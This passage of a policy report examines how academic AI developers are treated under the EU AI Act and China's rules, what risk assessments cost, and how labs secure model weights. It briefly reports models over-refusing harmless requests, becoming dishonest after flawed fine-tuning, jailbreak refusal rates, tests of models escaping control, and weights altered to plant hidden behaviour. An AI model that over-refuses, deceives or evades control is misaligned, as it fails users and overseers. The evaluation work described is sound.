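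The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list internal use that affects the rights of people in the EU as an example of placing a model on the market. Using a model to rank applicants would affect their rights in this way. Using it to summarise committee minutes would probably not count, because Recital 97 of the AI Act exempts purely internal processes that affect nobody's rights and are not essential to a service for others.

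### Sharing with research partners

The university next sends the weights to a second university for a joint experiment. Wernick and Meding read Article 2(6) as covering direct use by a research collaborator, so the model can stay outside the Act. If the partner is a company that also wants to try out product ideas, the purpose is no longer solely scientific, and the university may not know this. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2025) also criticises the exemptions for relying on a line between research and commerce that is often unclear in practice.

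The Commission considers a developer to have placed a model on the market when it first makes the model available there to a "downstream actor", meaning someone who will build on it. A company that intends to put the model in a product fits that description much better than a university repeating an experiment. A written agreement that limits the recipient to a named scientific project and forbids passing on the weights would be the developer's best evidence that Article 2(6) applies.

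### Free public release

Lawyers disagree most about the next step, posting the weights online for anyone to download. Wernick and Meding argue that this can make the Act apply even when the model accompanies a scientific paper. Article 2(6) mentions putting a model into service but not placing it on the market, and a free download can still count as placing it on the market. They also question whether uploading a model is part of research, since the team could finish its investigation without doing so. The European Commission gives a first upload to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market.

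The best argument against covering academic releases comes from the Act's definition of making a model available, which requires a supply "in the course of a commercial activity". Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on product law, whether a supply is commercial depends on the case, including how regularly the supplier provides goods, what kind of body it is and what it intends. Nonprofits can act commercially under that test, but charities and hobbyists who supply something occasionally normally do not. Defenders of academic release also cite the EU Charter's protection of scientific freedom, and argue that the Act is a product safety law while research does not make products.

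Wernick and Meding reply that the Act already protects scientific freedom through its written exceptions, which do not mention publication. They also read "commercial" to include professional activity in general. They point out that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as product safety.

The commercial-activity argument is convincing for a doctoral student who posts one model alongside a thesis, but much weaker for a consortium that releases numbered versions, publishes a roadmap and encourages businesses to adopt the model. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the point. The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a university planning a large public release would be wise to assume that the Act applies. In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission promised to prioritise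 guidance on Articles 2(6) and 2(8), mentioning medicines and medical devices in particular.

### Commercial use

If the university sells access to the model or licenses it for a company's products, neither research provision applies. The university is the model's provider, and the company has separate duties for whatever system it builds.

Licensing a model outside the EU does not necessarily keep it outside EU rules. Suppose ETH Zurich licensed an unreleased model to a Swiss company, which then sold a product containing it in Germany. Under the European Commission's reading, the model would reach the EU market with the product, and ETH would be its provider. ETH could shift that role to the company by clearly excluding distribution and use in the EU when it licensed the model. An American university's technology transfer office could do the same.

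### Duties that follow release

The Act does not specify how large a model must be to count as general-purpose. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the indicative test is whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The draft for public consultation had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission explains in a footnote that it judged several of its example models below 10^23 unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover, because they came from academic groups or research nonprofits and were for research only.

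That footnote shows that the Commission adjusted a threshold with academic developers in mind, but the change helps only small projects. At the H100 rates used earlier, 10^23 operations cost about $139,000. Among the language models in the first section's table, only EleutherAI's Comma v0.1 is below the threshold, at 8.4 × 10^22 operations. Apertus exceeds it by a factor of about 70.

The test is only a guide. A model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model is general-purpose even if it was trained with fewer than 10^23. Evo 2 exceeds the compute threshold, but it probably is not covered because it generates DNA sequences, which are not among the listed outputs.

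Once a general-purpose model is on the market, its provider's duties depend on its compute and its licence.

| Duty | Open-source model, no systemic risk | Other model, no systemic risk | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give documentation to developers who build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
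| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The open-source exemption removes most of the routine paperwork, but not the two duties concerning training data. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let people use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must not charge for it.

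The safest way to claim the research exemption conflicts with the conditions for open-source relief. Wernick and Meding suggest that researchers state that a model is solely for scientific research and restrict access and use accordingly, though they admit that this works poorly for general-purpose models. Under the guidelines, a licence that restricts a model to research is not an open-source licence, so if a court rejected the research argument, the university would not have the open-source relief either. For a general-purpose model, a fully open licence is probably legally safer, because it keeps the duties light even if the Act applies.

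### The systemic-risk threshold

The 10^25 threshold for systemic risk applies to a model's cumulative training compute. Recital 111 includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model, so a lab cannot rely only on the simple formula given earlier. A lab that enlarges a previous model, as Shanghai AI Laboratory did for Intern-S1-Pro, also has to count the compute used to train that previous model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it has capabilities or impact comparable to those of models above it.

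A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. Benchmark scores can help the provider rebut the presumption of systemic risk. Its safeguards can't, because the Commission considers them part of managing the risk, not evidence that the risk is absent. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its argument, so a university that expected to win would still need people and money for evaluation and security.

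Article 2(8) also exempts less than it first appears to when a model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Pistillo notes that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release. A university that intends to publish such a model should therefore begin assessing and reducing these risks during training.

### Adapting someone else's model

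The Commission has a much clearer rule for fine-tuning than the American states do. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. The indicative threshold is more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The lab in the earlier example uses 10^22 operations, costing about $14,000, to fine-tune a model that a company trained with 1.5 × 10^26. The threshold is a third of the original compute, or 5 × 10^25 operations, so the lab uses one five-thousandth of that amount. Reaching the threshold would cost about $69 million. Even a substantial academic project can stay below it. Apertus 1.5 added about 13% to the compute of the first version, so an outside lab that had done the same work would not have become the new version's provider.

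The lab may not know how much compute the original took. If it cannot reasonably estimate the figure, the European Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold:

- for a model with systemic risk, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or $4.6 million at H100 rates
- for any other general-purpose model, about 3.3 × 10^22 operations, or $46,000

An ordinary research grant could cover the second amount. Before adapting a poorly documented model, a lab should therefore try to estimate the original training compute from the model's parameter count and the size of its training data. The estimate will often allow the lab to use more compute before the obligations apply.

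A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them, unless the model has systemic risk. In that case, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties for the new version, because the original developer could not have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risks.

The rule has a safety weakness because a lab could remove a model's safeguards with far less compute than the threshold, publish the result and never become a provider. The Commission expects a modification that reaches the threshold to change a model's risks significantly. It accepts that few modifications currently meet the test and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

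### The Code of Practice and smaller providers

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. Of its three chapters, the one on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk, and the one on transparency exempts open-source models without systemic risk. An academic developer that releases an open-source model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP therefore mainly needs the copyright chapter. Under that chapter, the developer commits to respecting websites' instructions to crawlers, taking steps to prevent output that infringes copyright, and giving rights holders a way to complain.

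Smaller providers get concessions mostly in the safety and security chapter. They may include less detail in the report they send the EU's AI Office about a model and its risks, to reflect their size and capacity, and they can ask the office for help arranging outside evaluations. These concessions are for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and "small mid-caps", companies that have recently outgrown the SME category.

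The European Union's 2026 regulation uses existing Commission definitions of SMEs and small mid-caps. An SME has fewer than 250 staff and no more than €50 million in turnover or €43 million in assets. A small mid-cap has fewer than 750 staff and no more than €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets. ETH Zurich and EPFL each employ thousands of people, so neither qualifies, however few of them work on Apertus. Most other research universities would also have too many staff to qualify.

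A small nonprofit developer could meet the size limits for an SME, but it would also have to be an "enterprise", which the definition describes as a body engaged in an economic activity. A charity that claimed SME status would therefore weaken its argument that its free releases are not commercial. Wernick and Meding want the law to give public research institutions the same consideration as SMEs, because they too have limited legal and administrative capacity. That change would matter mainly to the first academic developer to train a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

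### How Apertus handled the European rules

Apertus came out on September 2, 2025, a month after the duties began, so it did not qualify for the two-year transition. Its makers did not rely on a research exemption. ETH Zurich said in its announcement that they had taken account of the Act's transparency obligations, as well as Swiss data protection and copyright law.

Apertus's developers published two EU documents with the model's weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. One is a public summary of the training content, which every provider of a general-purpose model must publish. The Commission's template asks for the types and main sources of data, the size of the collection, and the steps taken to honour copyright opt-outs and remove illegal material, but it does not require a list of every work. The other document addresses the Code of Practice. Because Apertus has an open-source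 licence, Apache 2.0, and was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, much of what the code asks about transparency was optional for it.

To follow the copyright policy when building the model, the team removed pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, including pages collected before the sites opted out. The team also provided addresses for people who want personal data or copyrighted material removed.

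The terms of use promised a filter that would let users screen out personal data covered by deletion requests, but at release the model page said none was available yet. The model was also released without a systemic-risk assessment or a security plan for the weights, which the Act did not require because the model was under the threshold. A successor with only 41% more compute than version 1.5 would need both.

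The case also shows that a joint project's provider can be hard to identify. The terms of use describe the Swiss National AI Institute, a partnership between ETH Zurich and EPFL, as the developer. The European Commission usually regards a consortium's coordinator as the provider, but says the consortium itself may be the provider, depending on the case. The partners have an interest in settling this before Apertus 2.0, since one of them might be responsible for a model with systemic risk.

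Apertus suggests that compliance below 10^25 FLOP is manageable for an academic developer that works openly. A team that already publishes its data sources, code and methods has most of the information needed for the EU summary. A university that kept its data secret would have more work to do and would be less comfortable publishing the summary.

### China's exemption for research bodies

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 15, 2023. They cover services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, industry associations, and educational and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering such a service to the public there. The exemption does not depend on training compute or on the scientific purpose that Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act requires.

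The university in the European example would therefore have fewer obligations in China during the early stages. It could train the model privately, share it with a company for product research and use it in its own offices without the measures applying. It would lose the exemption if it opened a chatbot to the public, even a free one. It would then have duties concerning training data, illegal content and users' personal information. If the service could influence public opinion, the university would also need a security assessment and have to file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

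It is less clear whether the Chinese measures cover publishing weights. They regulate services, including those offered through a programming interface, and a file that users run on their own computers is arguably not a service. If so, a Chinese university could release an open-weight model without falling under the measures, but a company that built a public chatbot from it would be covered. In the EU, by contrast, uploading the weights can itself make the university a provider.

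Research institutes that offer chatbots to the public do go through the Chinese process. In August 2023, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese Academy of Sciences were among the first organisations cleared to offer them, alongside companies such as Baidu. An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, added a general article that supports basic AI research and calls for better ethical rules and risk monitoring, but it did not remove the 2023 exemption.

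## Risk assessment and red-teaming in an academic lab

No academic or nonprofit developer is yet known to have a legal duty to assess catastrophic risks. Several do part of the work anyway, and their reports give some idea of what a full assessment would take. A full assessment has six steps: choosing which dangerous capabilities to test for, setting thresholds, running automated tests, bringing in experts, testing the safeguards and deciding whether to release the model.

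Developers seldom publish what these steps cost. The figures below are rough estimates for a general-purpose language model about the size of Apertus. They are based on assumed costs of $15,000 a month for a researcher, including overheads, and $1,000 a day for an outside specialist.

| Step | Staff | Access needed | Estimated cost | Can a lab do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose capabilities | One researcher for three weeks | Published frameworks | $10,000 | Yes, with a borrowed list |
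| Set thresholds | One researcher for three weeks | Published frameworks, scores of similar models | $10,000 | Yes, with a borrowed template |
| Run automated tests | One engineer for a month | Model weights, a few chips, public benchmarks | $15,000 | Yes, alone |
| Bring in experts | Ten specialists for five days each | Biologists, chemists, security researchers | $50,000 | Universities partly; most nonprofits must borrow |
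| Test safeguards | Two researchers for a month | Model weights, more chips | $30,000 | Yes, for the basic tests |
| Decide on release | A few senior staff and an outside reader for a day or two | Results of the other steps | $5,000 | Yes, ideally with an outsider |

The assessment would cost about $120,000 in total, which is a little over 1% of the estimated $10 million of chip time used for Apertus 1.5 and about 4% of the $2.75 million for Olmo 3. For a lab that spends $14,000 fine-tuning another developer's model, the assessment would cost almost nine times as much as the fine-tuning. Labs that train large models from scratch can therefore afford the assessment, but a lab that only adapts a model would have to rely mostly on the original developer's assessment.

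Staff time may be harder to find than money. The estimate includes more than four months of work by the lab's own people, which is a lot for a team as small as Marin's.

### Choosing capabilities and setting thresholds

A lab can start from an existing list of risks. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists seven areas to test: cyber attacks, biological and chemical hazards, persuasion and manipulation, scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and fraud by groups of AI agents. The list covers more than some of the laws do. For example, Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention persuasion.

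Templates exist for the written procedures too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers a sample document called *Safety Security Framework*. It draws on the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice and comes in an editable version, with French and Chinese translations. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), deals specifically with models whose weights are public. The team works at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University.

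The lab still has to decide where to focus its effort. A model that cannot operate a computer needs little testing for self-replication, but a model trained heavily on scientific papers needs more testing in biology and chemistry.

A threshold is a test result at which the developer has promised to act. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), its first report under the framework, Shanghai AI Laboratory set two thresholds for each risk area, a yellow line and a red line. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and one that crosses the red line should not be developed or deployed further. None of the models in the report crossed a red line.

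This scheme fits an open-weight developer badly, because nobody can control how a model is deployed once anyone can download it. Such a developer must already decide at the yellow line whether to publish. Lower thresholds would also be more useful to academic labs, whose models are unlikely to reach the levels that worry the largest companies. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked" capability levels to its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) to spot less extreme risks sooner.

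### Automated tests

Ai2 published unusually full safety results for its Olmo 3 and 3.1 models. It ran ten public benchmarks, using six during development and holding back four until the end. Holding some back matters because developers who keep running the same test can end up tuning a model to pass it.

Most of the ten tests give the model harmful requests, often disguised, and count how often it refuses. Two also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, to check whether the model refuses too much. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) uses multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge. Software marks all the answers.

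Almost all of the $15,000 in the table pays for the engineer, and the computing costs very little. Ai2 ran about 13,400 benchmark prompts three times each. If every answer took 5,000 tokens and the chips worked at a tenth of their training speed, doing this with a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 90 H100 hours, or $180.

Cheap tests can still reveal a lot about a new version. The Olmo 3 reasoning model refused 20% of the requests in one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), while version 3.1 refused 55%. On another set of disguised harmful requests, refusals rose from 26% to 72%. The newer version was also slightly less helpful, answering 92% of the harmless requests in that benchmark, down from nearly all.

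Academic labs can use the questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge, for free. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that its datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to build. Olmo 3.1's chat version answered about two-thirds of Ai2's sample of the questions correctly, compared with the quarter expected from guessing.

It is hard to say how worrying that is. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes WMDP's questions as textbook-like and the Virology Capabilities Test as much more informative, because the latter covers the practical know-how that laboratory work depends on. O'Brien and colleagues also found that models could answer many WMDP questions from the answer options alone, so they made a stricter version without those questions. A low WMDP score is therefore fairly reassuring, but a high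 score is mainly a reason for the lab to get better evidence.

Ai2's ten benchmarks do not test whether a model can carry out a cyber attack on its own or escape its developer's control. Those tests require an engineer to build a sealed-off network in which the model can act. Shanghai AI Laboratory has done this, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) describes version 1.5 of the lab's results. The hacking tests cover 32 simulated environments. In a separate set of standard hacking challenges, models solved easy and medium-difficulty tasks quickly but failed at tasks that required long planning, and they rarely recovered from a mistake.

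Researchers found that when only 1% to 5% of the training examples were flawed, models became dishonest on unrelated subjects too. This matters to any lab that fine-tunes models on data of mixed quality. Safety reminders in an agent's instructions gave only superficial protection against unsafe habits that the agent picked up while working.

Liu and colleagues tested seven open and six proprietary models, none from their own laboratory. Their cutoff of January 31, 2026 fell just before the release of Intern-S1-Pro, the laboratory's own trillion-parameter science model, so the report does not cover it. The report is good evidence that a research institute can run demanding tests, but not that it runs them before releasing its own models.

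Some academic models need hardly any risk assessment or red-teaming. On November 30, 2026, Ai2 released five small models for studying how language models learn. The largest has 2.7 billion parameters, and Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports that it was trained on 5.27 trillion tokens, or about 8.5 × 10^22 operations. All five are base models, which continue text and have not been trained to refuse requests, so a refusal test would reveal little about them.

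### Experts and human trials

Experts can judge whether an answer would help someone cause harm, which a benchmark cannot do. A university can find these experts more easily because its virologists and security researchers work on the same campus, though the work would take time away from their teaching and research. A computing nonprofit usually has to find them elsewhere.

Shanghai AI Laboratory relied on Concordia AI to carry out the biological and chemical evaluation for its 2025 report. Version 1.5 updated five of the seven areas, but not biology and chemistry. The laboratory may have left them out for reasons unrelated to Concordia AI's availability, but a developer that depends on a partner for an expert evaluation can repeat it only when the partner is available.

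The most direct evidence comes from giving people a model and observing what they can do with it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no language models. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

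The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a biosafety level 2 laboratory. They worked without instruction on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a benign virus in place of a dangerous one. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), not a significant difference. The models did seem to help with parts of the work. At growing cells, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of significance. The group with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the success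 rate with models was estimated at about 1.4 times the rate without them, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of a 6.6% success rate.

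Even the smaller trial would be too expensive and slow for most developers. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours in total. At an illustrative $20 an hour, their wages would be about $450,000, before the cost of staff, the laboratory, supplies and ethics review. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and two of the companies had released new models before the trial ended. An academic developer that ran such a trial for every model would spend several times the cost of the other six steps and would probably get the results after its planned publication date.

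Most labs will therefore be unable to run their own trial, but they can use the result of this one. If a lab's model does clearly worse on biology tests than the models of mid-2025, the trial is some evidence that the lab's model will not turn novices into capable virologists. However, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because newer tools built for biology make fewer errors. The trial also did not include trained biologists, who may be better at spotting a model's mistakes. The result gives little reassurance about models stronger than those of mid-2025, as the best academic models of late 2026 may be.

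### Testing the safeguards

A company that runs its own model can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, and it can change these protections at any time. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the nonprofit SecureBio, reports that models' scores on its test of biology safeguards change from day to day, which is evidence that companies keep adjusting the safeguards. SecureBio publishes a running record of the results, and an academic lab could borrow the method.

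The only safeguards on an open-weight model are those built into the released file. This helps the lab a little, because a test of the file stays valid, whereas a company has to keep repeating its tests. The drawback is more serious, because users can retrain the model and the lab cannot repair copies already downloaded. The lab therefore has to test both the model's refusals and what the model can do once somebody has removed them.

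The *Deep Ignorance* study tried a different kind of safeguard, which was to keep dangerous biology out of the training data. It came from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The filter had two stages:

- A program looked for 6,178 technical terms and flagged any document that contained at least two of them, which caught about 8% of the main training data.
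- A small language model then read the flagged documents and decided which ones to remove. It had learned from about 198,000 labelled examples.

The researchers tested two filtering methods, one that removed every flagged document and one that used both stages. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, then compared them.

On the stricter version of WMDP's biology questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones scored between 34% and 37%, while guessing would score 25%. General knowledge scores hardly changed. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not a large amount of training, and expect obtaining good data to be the harder part for an attacker.

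Filtering added less than 1% to the number of training operations, but it cost about 19% as much as training one model. Filtering used 80 H100s for a day and a half, or about 2,900 chip-hours, while training one model took 15,600. At $2 per chip-hour, filtering cost roughly $5,800 and training $31,000. A $476,000 computing contract covered all the pretraining runs.

Filtering time grows with the amount of data, so at the same rate, filtering Apertus 1.5's total of 17 trillion tokens would take around 89,000 chip-hours and cost $178,000. That is less than 2% of the estimated cost of training Apertus, although a multilingual model would also need term lists in other languages. A lab has to make decisions about filtering before training starts, so it cannot leave its risk assessment until the model is finished. A lab that fine-tunes a company's model cannot filter the data the company has already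 trained it on.

The study tested only small models without chatbot training, and used only multiple-choice questions. Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information that a user supplied, and none of the defences held against every attack. Filtering also seems to work better for precise scientific knowledge than for general bad behaviour such as toxic language.

### Deciding on release

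Release, the last step, takes few resources but is the hardest to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, including the unfiltered one, and pointed out that the models were weaker than comparable open models already available. They withheld the documents that the filter had removed.

Comparing a model with what is already public is a sensible test for most academic releases. It works less well if every developer uses it, because developers can then use each release to justify the next, slightly stronger one. It also doesn't help a lab whose model is the best of its kind.

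A lab can also withhold everything. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) keeps its code and data private for biosecurity reasons and offers them to suitable people on request, after a review. Somebody has to answer those requests for years, perhaps long after the grant has ended, and other scientists cannot freely check the results.

Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI* argues for openness because outsiders need the data, code and training process to check a developer's safety claims, and should not have to rely on its assurances. This concern and the worry about releasing hazardous material are both reasonable. The compromise from EleutherAI is to publish the models, methods and test results but withhold the small part that is hazardous in itself, which largely addresses both.

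### Biology models below the thresholds

The case for testing is often stronger for a specialised biology model than for a chatbot trained with far more compute. *From prompts to genomes* reports that genome language models have produced working bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) that differ substantially from known ones. Bacteriophages do not infect people, but the result shows that such models can help design functioning genomes.

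General AI agents could make biology tools easier to use, because an agent can run specialised software for someone who lacks the training. A university that releases such a tool therefore has to consider untrained users with a capable AI assistant as well as experts. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) examines this combination of agents and tools for the large AI companies.

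Many of the tests described above do not work on these models. Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, continues genetic sequences and does not hold conversations, so it cannot refuse a request. Its main safeguard is training data that excludes certain viruses. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that this exclusion made the model worse at predictions about human viruses. That is the intended effect of such a safeguard, but it also makes Evo 2 less useful for vaccine and antiviral research. Later training can weaken such exclusions, as Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* explains.

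A small team can at least carry out a written assessment. The *Protein Set Transformer* paper, which presents a model of viral proteins, reports that 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans and 1% infect mammals. The developers also noted that the model works at the level of whole proteins, and judged the risk to be low. An exercise like this takes days and costs almost nothing. But the developers assessed their own model, and the share of dangerous viruses in the training data is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Testing the model on those viruses would have given stronger evidence.

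Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* found that fewer than 3% of the biology models in its database had any safeguards, such as data filtering, risk evaluations or access controls. The most capable models tended to have more safeguards. Epoch AI's later *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* enlarged the survey to 1,196 models and classed 72 of them as notable.

Many biology models probably need no safeguards, so the 3% figure is less worrying than it sounds. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, two research organisations, looked more closely at 57 leading tools. They rated 13 red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning each needs its own assessment, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. About half of the leading tools therefore deserve at least further review. A funder with limited money would do more good by paying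 for assessments of those 28 than by asking every biology lab to write a framework.

Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that in August 2026 RAND recommended protecting biological tools and datasets in addition to regulating the large AI companies. But restricting access can weaken oversight. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) notes that several leading academic tools remain open while some companies keep their latest models private, which may prevent some misuse but can also make it harder for outsiders to see what the models can do.

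### Sharing the work

Much of an assessment is the same for every lab. If ten labs each spent $120,000, the total would be $1.2 million. If they shared the list of capabilities, the thresholds and the testing software, they could pay for them roughly once and cut the total to about $885,000. A standing group of experts would probably save more.

Some shared tools already exist. Shanghai AI Laboratory's DeepSafe toolkit brings together more than 25 safety datasets. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for frontier risks, with contributors from several Beijing bodies, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations.

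It is less certain whether government institutes will test academic models themselves. *Deep Ignorance* is the best evidence that they might, because seven of its ten authors had a post at the UK institute. But that was joint research on a question that interested the institute, not a service that any university can request. An institute with limited staff has good reason to test the most capable company models first. In the EU, most universities are too large to qualify for the AI Office's help with outside evaluations.

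*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's frontier AI law, concludes that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. University labs could supply some of the evaluators the state lacks, provided that it deals with their conflicts of interest.

Academic developers already test one another's models informally. Ai2's safety results include scores for Apertus and for MBZUAI's K2-V2. On the jailbreak set where Olmo 3.1's chat version refused 85% of requests, Apertus refused 44%. K2-V2 refused almost every harmful request in another benchmark, but it also answered only 6% of the harmless ones. Anyone can check these results because the weights are public. A score as extreme as 6% could come from a mistake in how Ai2 ran the model, which is a good reason to let the model's developers reply before publication.

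The conflict of interest can bias a review in either direction. Labs compete for grants and attention, so they have a reason to make a rival look worse. Ai2 acknowledges this pressure in its comments on a chat benchmark, saying that smaller labs are "incentivized to maximize the benchmark". Labs also help each other, as when Ai2 thanks the Apertus and Marin teams for their feedback on Olmo 3. A reviewer who expects to need the same favour later may go easy on a colleague.

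Involving people from outside academia does not remove the problem. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI companies, helped to fund the trial by Hong and colleagues and had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication, although the funders had no authority over the design. Evaluators, companies and regulators also all hire from the same small group of specialists. Since working on the Carnegie report, one writer has moved to Anthropic, another to a California state agency, and an adviser to OpenAI.

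For ordinary benchmarks, openness is probably enough to address conflicts of interest. A consortium could assign each model to a lab that shares no current grant with its developer, and publish the prompts and answers so that others can repeat the test. Publishing answers to the most hazardous biology questions could itself cause harm, so a government institute should run those tests for academic developers, even if it leaves the rest to the labs.

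## Protecting model weights on university computers

A lab that finds a dangerous capability during testing can decide not to publish the model, but this achieves little if somebody has already copied the weights.

### When theft matters

Most academic developers publish their weights, so theft does harm mainly if it happens before release. Someone who stole the next version of Apertus a month before its launch would gain a month's head start. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. If a lab cancels the release or never planned one, the weights need protection for as long as the model could do harm.

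A lab has to secure the weights before it has its test results. Training produces saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, and the later ones are nearly as capable as the finished model. If the lab trains on an ordinary shared cluster and only then tests for dangerous abilities, those checkpoints may already have been on the cluster for weeks.

The state laws focus on the period before release. California's SB 53, as the Legislature passed it, requires a large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. New York and Illinois have the same rule for large developers, so it doesn't apply to small charities in any of the three states.

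SB 53 sets no minimum security standard. The developer chooses and publishes its own practices, and must then follow them. The law also doesn't define "unreleased". A lab that publishes only its finished model still holds unreleased weights, such as checkpoints from before safety training. Weights it shares in confidence with a research partner are probably unreleased too.

A university with weak security has an incentive to publish its model, because publishing is the cheapest way to end the duty to protect it. The main check on this incentive is the separate duty to assess the model's risks before release.

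The EU's Code of Practice has a similar cut-off. A developer that signs its safety and security chapter agrees to protect a systemic-risk model until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The code's security measures also don't apply to any model less capable than one that people can already download. Open-weight models stronger than Apertus 2.0 already exist, so it would probably be exempt even if it crossed the threshold of 10^25 operations. The AI Act's more general duty to secure the model would still apply.

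For an open-weight developer, tampering may be a bigger worry than theft. An intruder who altered the weights just before release could plant a hidden behaviour in the file that everyone downloads from the official source. SB 53 covers modification, but RAND's report deals only with theft and copying. An easy partial defence is to compute a cryptographic fingerprint of each checkpoint, keep the fingerprints on a separate machine and publish the final one so that users can check their downloads. This would reveal a swapped file but not poisoned training data.

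Academic models are also easier to steal than the largest company models because their weights take up less storage. RAND assumes that frontier weights fill terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice. At the usual two bytes per parameter, Apertus's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive and takes under two minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

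### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 specialists from AI companies, government and the security industry. It listed 38 ways to steal model weights and estimated which of five classes of attacker could carry out each one. Each of its five security levels (SL1 to SL5) describes the protection a developer would need against one of those classes, and includes the protections of the levels below it.

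| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard, approval by several people, the US standard NIST SP 800-171 or an equivalent |
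| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers of security |

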